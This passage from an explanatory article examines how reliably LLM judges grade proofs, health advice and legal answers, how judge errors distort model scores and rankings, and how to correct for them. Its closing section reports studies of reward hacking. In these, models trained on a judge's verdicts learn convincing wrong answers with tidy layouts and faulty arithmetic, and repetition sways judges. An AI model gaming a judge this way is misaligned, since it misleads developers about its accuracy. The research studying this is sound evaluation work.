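This leniency matters most in fields where most proofs are wrong. The experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations, which tend to follow a standard method. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, they passed only 27%.

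### Cheap and expensive judges on 200 proofs

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asked whether cheap models can grade proofs as well as the strongest models. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, a 2025 collection of 1,000 attempts at problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An expert had marked each attempt out of 7, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The judges were given the problem, a correct solution and the attempt.

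The table covers a sample of 200 proofs. The experts passed 57 and failed 143. The error counts follow from the paper's agreement rates and F1 scores.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | 20 | 5 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | 16 | 12 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | 25 | 4 | $32.45 |
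| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.655 | 29 | 3 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | 36 | 5 | $0.71 |
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | 0 | 57 | $0 |

Two of the three cheap judges did about as well as Opus and Gemini, and GPT-OSS cost a hundredth as much as Opus. The top four are too close to rank. GPT-OSS's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%, while DeepSeek's four runs averaged 88.1%.

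Most of the judges' errors were in passing proofs that the experts had failed. Opus did this 25 times and failed only four proofs that the experts had passed. DeepSeek was the only judge that made both kinds of error about equally often.

The marking scale explains some of this generosity. The experts could give any mark from 0 to 7, but the prompt allowed the judges only 0, 1, 6 or 7. If a proof deserved a 4 or 5, the judge had to choose between a harsh 1 and a 6, which counted as a pass. Grayzel also ran the three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs and counted a pass only when all three agreed. This rule wrongly passed 45 proofs. The experts had given 32 of them a 4 or 5, and the other 13 a 3 or less.

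Requiring all three judges to agree to pass a proof is a good way to avoid false passes, but it wrongly failed 76 of the 341 good proofs. A majority vote wrongly failed only 30 good proofs, but it passed 107 bad ones.

Some of the disputes were about conventions. GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs without seeing the earlier marks, and agreed with the experts on 15 and with the judges on 10. Its reasons often depended on one technical decision, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A correct argument can lose marks on such a point, so a false pass doesn't always mean that the judge missed a mathematical mistake.

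Each prompt also included a correct solution, which judges often lack in practice. Grayzel cites another 2026 study in which cheap judges worked without one and were about 10% less accurate than the strongest models. The correct solution probably left the judges less to work out themselves, as it did for the finance questions in *No Free Labels*.

### Small errors in good proofs

A judge can reach 85% agreement without being good at finding subtle errors if many of the bad proofs are obviously bad. For a harder test, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planted errors such as imprecise notation or a theorem applied without justification. Each error matched a specific deduction in the marking scheme. Most of the text came from a correct proof, so the flawed versions should read almost as well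 as the originals.

Two experts marked the 48 solutions independently. They gave the same mark out of 7 in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. Their weighted kappa was 0.76. This measure compares the average squared gap between two graders' marks with the average expected if their marks were paired at random, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point one. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

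The sample is small, and all 48 solutions answer the same six problems, but the result fits the idea that judges do worse when a flawed proof looks like a good one. The gap between judges and experts may be narrower on pass/fail decisions. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement between human graders in competitions with pass/fail marking, only a few points above the best judges in Grayzel's test. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different proofs.

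Ospanov and colleagues also tried a grading method in which a model first writes an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair each argument is, with more ratings for the marks that look most promising. This raised weighted kappa by 26.4% compared with an earlier proof grader and cut the grading error by 14%, without retraining.

### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

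In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of a judge, which isn't possible in medicine or law. The author writes the theorem and every step as code in a formal proof language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The false rule about divisibility would fail this check however well it read, because the rule itself would need a proof.

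When a proof is written in Lean, a program checks every step, so a judge's opinion of the steps is unnecessary. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, together with a Lean version. People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove, because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

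Translating ordinary proofs into Lean also takes a lot of work. Gonzalez and colleagues note that this limits the size of formal test sets, and Grayzel expects people to keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until formal tools cover much more of research mathematics. A proof checker also doesn't help a grader decide how much partial credit a student's half-finished argument deserves.

### Health advice that pleases the wrong readers

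A general reader can tell whether health advice is clear and kind. A professional also checks whether it is safe for the person asking, whether it follows current guidelines and whether it leaves out anything important.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert. For each field, ten lay people also chose the answers they thought were better.

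| Agreement between | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts and other experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts only moderately more often than the 50% expected by chance. It agreed with lay people much more often. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences.

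Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert seems to have made little difference. All of its agreement rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers compared its choice with one group verdict on each of the 25 questions. In that case, the instruction raised its agreement by one question in each field.

In the written explanations, one dietitian objected to an answer that didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed problems like these and repeated details from the answers instead.

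GPT-4 also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The professionals liked useful detail but worried that too much could confuse or frighten a client. One psychologist preferred a short answer about symptoms partly because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and could worry unnecessarily. Someone without clinical experience could easily mistake extra length for a strength in this case.

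The study can't show whether GPT-4 was too generous overall, because GPT-4 only compared answers in pairs. The dangers it missed suggest that it would have passed some harmful advice if it had graded the answers one at a time. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current judge would probably detect more of these dangers.

Newer studies can settle this only if they include experts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight judges run on local hardware with two commercial judges, using feedback that small models had written for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two of the local judges agreed with the commercial judges at a level statistically indistinguishable from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. But no dental hygienist had graded any of the feedback, and Claude had written the training examples.

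DeShong and colleagues present this as a way to narrow the candidates before experts grade the feedback, and they say that judges can agree and all be wrong. One commercial judge reported invented facts that none of the other judges found. The researchers treat this as a warning sign about that judge, but it could also have been the only one to notice a real problem, and only an expert could tell.

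### One missing section number

Someone without legal training may accept a legal opinion because its conclusion sounds fair. A lawyer also checks which provision decides the issue and whether the facts meet its requirements.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three qualified examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam-style questions. For each answer, all the graders had the same question, official answer and grading rules.

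One answer, C1, concluded correctly that a company had to pay a supplier for refrigerators. It cited Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, on when a change of directors affects outsiders, and discussed good faith. But it didn't name Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that is decisive in the official answer. Two other answers, C2 and C3, also left it out. The table shows all three marks out of 10.

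| Grader | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The examiners agreed that C1 reached the right conclusion but omitted the section number. They disagreed about how much the omission mattered. The rules allow 0 or 1 mark for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to mark an answer with this omission. Examiner A thought the reasoning failed without the decisive section. B and C gave credit because the candidate had discussed the idea behind it.

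It is therefore hard to say whether the LLM judges were too generous. The first three gave C1 4.5 to 5 marks too many by A's standard, but 1 to 2.5 too few by the standards of B and C. All three noticed the error, since they named Section 1023/1 in their written reasons.

The disagreement was confined to answers to the question about the refrigerators. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. On that question, alpha was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the three main LLM judges. On the other two exam questions, it was 0.75 for both groups.

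None of the 26 LLM judges consistently agreed with A. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, but it gave C1 a 5.5 and its marks for the other answers were erratic. Twenty-two of the judges averaged at least 5 on the three disputed answers. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the average examiner will almost certainly get one that does not apply A's stricter reading, which the rules also allow.

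However, the evidence for a majority view is weak. Two examiners disagreed with one on three answers to the same question, and three other examiners might have split the other way.

Some judges made clearer mistakes. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote that the candidates' reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but still gave marks reserved for good reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5, for all 15 answers.

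Eight of the judges had also taken the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast scored only 8 out of 30, but as a judge it sided with B and C more clearly than the models that scored 20. All the judges had the official answer, so this doesn't show that a judge can do without legal knowledge. When the researchers withheld the answer from the three main judges, their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

### Strict on short answers, lenient on long ones?

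The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict. It compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. Two of the researchers also rated GPT-4o's answers, and the judge agreed with them 88.3% of the time. It rejected 15% of the answers they considered correct and accepted only about 3% of those they considered wrong.

The judge rejected some answers that were consistent with the official one but gave less detail. The two human raters had the official answer and the relevant documents, but no specialist legal training. A lawyer might have agreed with the judge that some of the missing details mattered, just as Examiner A treated a missing section number as enough to reject an answer.

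Longer legal opinions are harder to grade. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write full opinions on 81 German public-law cases. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words and cite 52 provisions each. Three LLM judges compared each opinion with the reference solution, and the researchers used the median score.

They also submitted three controls for each case. The reference solution scored 100 out of 100. An expert's solution to a different case scored 0, and so did an essay that only repeated the facts of the case. The solution to the wrong case was well-organised legal German full of citations, so it would have scored well if the judges had rewarded these features regardless of the content.

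But as Zubaer and colleagues point out, these are the easy cases. A judge that has the reference solution can reject an answer about the wrong dispute without any legal skill. The controls don't test whether a judge can detect that a relevant-looking opinion misreads a provision or reaches the opposite result.

A small follow-up suggests that the three judges were too lenient on such errors. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, graded 21 of the essays. It ranked them in much the same order and agreed on the scores of the worst ones, but its scores rose by only about 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the original judges' scores. Its written reasons suggest it took off more for invented provisions and reversed conclusions. The benchmark has no human grades, so Opus may have been too strict.

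Models that wrote longer opinions also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71 between average length and average score. Longer opinions may be more complete, or the judges may favour length, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement among four LLM judges grading answers to exams for aspiring Brazilian judges. The LLM judges ranked 23 models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. They gave an average of 9.96 out of 10 to answers from a model that had seen the official marking rubrics, while the best model without the rubrics averaged 6.97.

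Like the German controls, this is reassuring about the top of the scale. But no human examiner checked the scores, so, as Pires and colleagues acknowledge, the judges could all have missed the same legal error or rewarded the same formal style. The rankings also average over 74 questions, which can hide many mistakes on individual answers. In the German study, rank correlations between pairs of judges were at least 0.95 for models but only about 0.8 for individual essays.

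BenGER, another German benchmark that Zubaer and colleagues describe, did compare its judge with human markers and found a kappa of 0.60. That is moderate agreement, but it is hard to say whether it is good without knowing how well German examiners agree with each other.

### How much do experts disagree?

Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many German examiners marked the same law exam answers. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Two examiners would usually disagree by less, because the gap between the highest and lowest marks tends to grow as more people mark the answer. Still, an AI judge could be several points away from one examiner's mark and well within the range of the others.

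Business questions show a similar pattern. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked six models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions, with two experts marking each answer. The correlation between the two experts' rankings was only 0.34, which means that, if there were no ties, they put about 67% of pairs of answers in the same order. Agreement rose to 0.43 when the researchers ranked the answers by how many items each one met on a checklist for that question.

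The experts often disagreed about similar answers, but they could still recognise a large difference in quality. On 33 questions, the researchers mixed in an answer written by a human expert, and it came first in 74% of the rankings.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or fatigue, and more careful marking can reduce it. But it wouldn't settle the dispute about Section 1023/1, because all the graders had noticed the same omission and both readings fit the rules. The exam board would have to decide how many marks to deduct for the omission.

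Disagreement among examiners affects how confident a judge should be. If 5 out of 10 counts as a pass, two of the three Thai examiners would pass answer C1 and one would fail it. A judge that is 95% confident that C1 passes agrees with the majority, but is probably overconfident about whether the next examiner would pass it. A judge could reasonably be 95% confident in rejecting the proof about 6, because the proof's second sentence is false no matter who marks it.

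## Does the error change the scores and rankings of models?

Developers usually look at a model's average score or rank, not at single verdicts. A judge's errors nearly always change the scores, but the ranking can stay the same if the errors affect all the models similarly. The ranking goes wrong when the judge is more lenient with some models than others. The best evidence that rankings stay mostly correct comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), where a small judge put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of five benchmarks.

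### How the errors add up

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly. The judge passes correct answers at its true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong answers at its false-positive rate (FPR), so the model's reported pass rate is

reported = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Take a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones.

| True accuracy | From correct answers | From wrong answers | Reported pass rate |
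|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 74% |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 78% |
| 95% | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 88% |

The judge inflates the scores of both the 60% and 70% models and shrinks the gap between them from 10 points to 4. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which is 0.4 here. The ranking stays the same as long as the judge has the same error rates for both models and passes correct answers more often than wrong ones.

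The model with 95% accuracy scores too low because it gives the judge few wrong answers to pass and many correct ones to reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that scores are too high for models with accuracy below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low for models above it. For this judge, that threshold is 83%.

A smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. If two equally good models each answered 500 questions and their results were independent, their pass rates would differ by 4 points or more about one time in seven. The shares of their answers that were actually correct would differ by 10 points or more only about one time in a thousand.

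A judge that scores answers poorly can still rank models well. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions using reference answers. Mistral 7B agreed with human graders much less often than the best judges did, but its ranking of the models had a 0.98 correlation with the human ranking. Random errors also do little harm to rankings. When *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped a judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, the rankings barely moved. But random flips don't simulate a judge that favours particular models.

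### When the weaker model wins

Suppose the 60% model writes more persuasively, so that 70% of its wrong answers pass. Its reported pass rate is then 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82%, higher than the better model's 78%. Any false-positive rate above 60% on the weaker model's answers would reverse the order.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge was Mistral Large.

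| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers passed | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers passed | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Reported pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |

(The error rates come from a third of the questions and the other figures from the rest, so they don't fit the formula exactly.)

Gemma 3 was 5 points better than Qwen but appeared 13 points worse, mainly because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Fluent wrong answers were not the main cause, since both models' wrong answers passed at similar rates. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, by 12 points, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3.

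Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. The judge was given each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. But an answer counted as correct if the letter was right. If Gemma sometimes chose the right letter after thin or faulty reasoning, the judge was right to reject it, but the rejection still counted as an error.

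A scorer can be accurate overall and still have this kind of bias. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic scorer that combined fixed rules with an LLM judge to flag made-up claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, but the share of sound responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain much of that range.

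A matched test on 300 cases is more convincing. The scorer measured a 9.3-point rise in the rate of made-up claims from one follow-up prompt. The language model that Crayton used as the reference measured a rise of only 2.3 points, and the true rise could have been zero. Crayton compared prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to models. In web search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that LLM judges favoured LLM-based ranking systems strongly enough to reverse the order of two types of system.

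### Working back to the true accuracy

If the error rates are known, the pass-rate formula can run backwards:

a = (reported − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the model with a reported pass rate of 74%, this gives (0.74 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 60%, its true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. To estimate the error rates, people grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded.

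The judge's error rates have to be measured on answers from the model being scored. For the persuasive 60% model, using its own false-positive rate of 70% gives (0.82 − 0.7) / 0.2 = 60%. Using the other model's rate of 50% gives (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 80%, which increases its false lead from 4 points to 10. In the biology test, Fiedler corrected both models' scores with Qwen's error rates, as a team might if it had human grades only for its current model, and Gemma then appeared 33 points worse than Qwen.

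Using each model's own rates didn't make the comparison reliable. Mistral Large passed Gemma's correct answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, so the formula divides by 0.09 and magnifies sampling error more than tenfold. The 95% interval for the gap between the models ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. Another method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy on the human-graded sample and relies less on the judge when it is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 5.

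Even with a decent judge, the correction needs a fair number of human grades. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with an overall pass rate of 30%. Estimating the true accuracy to an interval 10 points wide takes about 200 human-graded answers, however many answers the judge grades.

With too few human grades, correcting a good judge can make its ranking of models worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate in Chatbot Arena, treating human votes as the truth. They counted how often each method recovered the exact order across 100 random splits of the data.

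| Judge | Share of data used to estimate error rates | Exact order, uncorrected | Exact order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

A team that has to collect human grades anyway could use them to estimate accuracy and skip the judge. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, a judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time before its corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the same number of human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier set of comparisons.

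The correction doesn't help when a judge finds no failures. If a judge catches a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, the correction multiplies the reported failure rate by five to get the true rate, but a reported rate of zero stays zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case and concludes that only independent data, such as human grades, could put any limit on the true failure rate.

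### When the error rates are only roughly known

A small human-graded sample gives only a range for each error rate. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and between 40% and 60% of wrong ones. If a model's reported pass rate is 74%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 68%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a way to narrow this down, called constrained maximum likelihood estimation:

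- People grade a small sample of answers, and the judge grades that sample and a much larger one.
- The small sample gives a range for each of the judge's two error rates. The default is a 75% credible interval, meaning a range that contains the true rate with 75% probability given the sample and a neutral starting assumption.
- The method then looks for the accuracy and error rates that make all the observed grades most probable, without letting the error rates leave their ranges.

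(The paper estimates failure rates, so its "true positives" are failures that the judge catches.)

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the human grades only to measure the judge. This method also uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy, as some earlier methods do. It adds limits on the error rates, which make the estimate steadier when there are few human grades. If the limits are too tight to include the true rates, they bias the estimate, and extra judge verdicts won't remove that bias.

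The gains are useful but modest. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best earlier methods, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. Setting separate limits for verdicts at different confidence levels cut the mean squared error by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error roughly 16% smaller. A judge's confidence can therefore be useful even when it is too high, as long as the judge's error rate differs between confidence levels.

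### Ranking models without grading them

All these corrections need human grades. Remeli and Hardt asked whether a judge could rank models by accuracy without human grades, just by comparing the models' answers in pairs.

To turn the verdicts into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, θ, and assumes that the probability of model i beating model j is

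p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger model's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts, then sorts the models by strength. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, but update after each game instead of fitting all the results at once.

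A poor judge can still rank models correctly if many of its verdicts are pooled. Suppose the models from the earlier example, with 60% and 70% accuracy, make independent errors. Only the better model is right on 28% of questions, and only the weaker one on 18%. On the other 54%, both are right or both are wrong. If the judge picks the correct answer in 65% of the pairs where only one model is right, and chooses at random in the rest, the better model wins 51.5% of comparisons. Over thousands of comparisons, that small lead is enough to rank the two models correctly.

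The ranking also depends heavily on how the judge decides the uninformative pairs, where neither answer is more correct than the other. If the weaker model wins 53% of them because it writes better, it wins overall.

### Five benchmarks with known answers

Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with answer keys, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It saw two answers and had to choose the one it judged more likely to be correct. The table shows the share of model pairs whose order differed from a ranking by true accuracy. In direct grading, the same judge marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect.

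| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Wrong order, pairwise | Wrong order, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 492 | 12 | 6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 126 | 10 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,318 | 27 | 7% | 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 4,583 | 13 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 500 | 11 | 20% | 38% |

(The direct-grading figures for the first four benchmarks follow from the paper's rank correlations.)

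These are good results for a small judge, but they may slightly overstate how well it ranks models, because they exclude models whose accuracy was within one point of another's. Including those models on GSM8K raised the share of misplaced pairs only from about 7% to 9%.

Pairwise comparison did better than direct grading only on SimpleQA, where the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer just 4.9% of the questions itself. Remeli and Hardt therefore argue that pairwise comparison is the safer choice when nobody knows how good the judge is. Their results for other judges on SimpleQA are more mixed.

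| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Wrong order, pairwise | Wrong order, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 22% | 38% |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

(The paper gives 20% for gpt-oss-20b in its main text, but an appendix figure implies 22%.)

A random ranking would misplace 50% of pairs on average, so the pairwise rankings from Phi-4 and Gemma were not much better than chance. The evidence that a judge can rank models on questions it can't answer comes mostly from the two gpt-oss models.

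Direct grading failed with Phi-4 because it counted most "I don't know" replies as wrong answers. This penalised cautious models such as Claude, whereas the true ranking excluded questions that a model declined to answer.

Gemma made the opposite mistake and marked 91% of attempted answers correct. It marked wrong only 8% to 22% of the answers from the three weakest models, whose true accuracies were 4% to 11%, and 1% to 2% of the answers from the three strongest, whose true accuracies were 45% to 54%. Its scores were far too high, but they put the models in mostly the right order.

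A correct ranking also doesn't show how accurate the models are. Bradley-Terry strengths are purely relative, so a model that is right only 10% of the time could come first if the others do worse. On SimpleQA, the most accurate model was right on only 54% of the questions it attempted.

### Text that won't stop

In almost 58% of the comparisons in *Correct Looks Better*, both answers were correct or both were wrong. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using only these comparisons, the ranking still put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. The judge must have been responding to something other than whether an answer was correct, which the more accurate models also did better.

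One such cue was repetition. Some models don't stop after their final answer, but repeat the last sentence or invent new questions and answer them. On BIG-Bench Hard, the researchers found this in 65% of answers, with rates from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B.

To test whether repetition affects the verdict, researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer repeated itself and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer in each pair. With the original texts, o3 chose answer A 65% of the time, compared with 29% when A had the repeated text and 81% when B had it.

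In the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference between the two versions shrank from 52 points to 7. The remaining 7 points could be chance, though with so few pairs the effect could also be as large as 21 points. But o3 seems to have judged by correctness where it could and otherwise by repetition. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct would presumably rely on repetition in these pairs too.

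### Why other studies find that style matters more

Remeli and Hardt also added answer length, headings, bold text and lists as variables in the Bradley-Terry model, to separate their effect from the strength of the models being ranked. Neither this nor correcting for judges that favour their own model family changed the rankings much. The correction for length and formatting didn't cover tone or convincing detail, so a confident wrong answer in plain text would have kept its advantage.

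*Style Outweighs Substance* reached a more pessimistic conclusion by rewriting one model's answers and leaving its rivals' unchanged, which removes the usual correlation between good writing and accuracy. That correlation was still present in *Correct Looks Better*, since the weakest models often wrote badly too. The bias towards stronger models that Stephan and colleagues found in mathematics would also help rank models correctly.

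The prompts also differed. Remeli and Hardt's judges had to pick the answer more likely to be correct, while those in *Style Outweighs Substance* gave an overall preference. Nobody had trained the models in *Correct Looks Better* to score well with the judge. A developer could easily stop a model from repeating itself, which would improve its ranking without making it more accurate.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to open-ended questions. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. They built a Bradley-Terry ranking from each judge's verdicts and one from the human votes. The rankings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots differently from the human ranking. The rankings from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each differed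 on 6 pairs, and the ranking from GPT-6 Luna differed on 15.

More verdicts would probably not have helped Luna much. For 16 of the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference, its verdicts did not reliably match that preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 comparisons per pair. Luna also favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove a bias like that.

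Haiku came closer to the human ranking than the larger Opus did, but Han and Kim attribute this to similar preferences, not better judgment. Their study shows that the choice of judge can change a ranking, but without an answer key it can't show which judge was right.

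## What happens when models are trained to please such a judge?

A judge that ranks models fairly well can still provide a poor training signal. A model trained on its verdicts learns to write whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers that look right. In the clearest experiment, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

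### How an occasional mistake becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm has no check on correctness other than the judge's scores, so if the judge accepts a wrong answer, training makes answers like it more common.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a model's tidy wrong answers and 20% of its messy ones. At first, 30% of the wrong answers are tidy, so the judge accepts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of them. After training, 90% are tidy, and the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. The false-positive rate has about doubled, even though the judge hasn't changed and the model makes as many mistakes as before.

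A rewarded mistake can be a simple arithmetic error. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

A judge with a blind spot accepts the same mistake every time, so the model is steadily rewarded for making it. Random errors do less harm, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer by chance will often reject it next time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites tests in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training.

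Regularly rewarding mistakes doesn't always do measurable damage. Zhang trained small coding models with tests that passed some faulty programs. In the main experiment, this inflated the reward by about 8 points, but on new problems the model did only 0.2 points worse than one trained with stricter tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training either. But the runs were short and the tests were fixed, and an LLM judge may offer more ways to win undeserved approval.

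### 94% accepted, 20% correct

Zhou used GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and got the main results with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then judged them itself without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou ran this cycle twice.

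A check that neither the judge nor the training used compared the final answers with the answer key to show whether higher scores meant better mathematics. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made it a more lenient judge. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, this judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the increase. They had a clean layout and faulty arithmetic.

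Zhou also repeated the training with the exact-match check as the reward. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three. Because the training method and data were the same, this is good evidence that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

### Would other judges have noticed?

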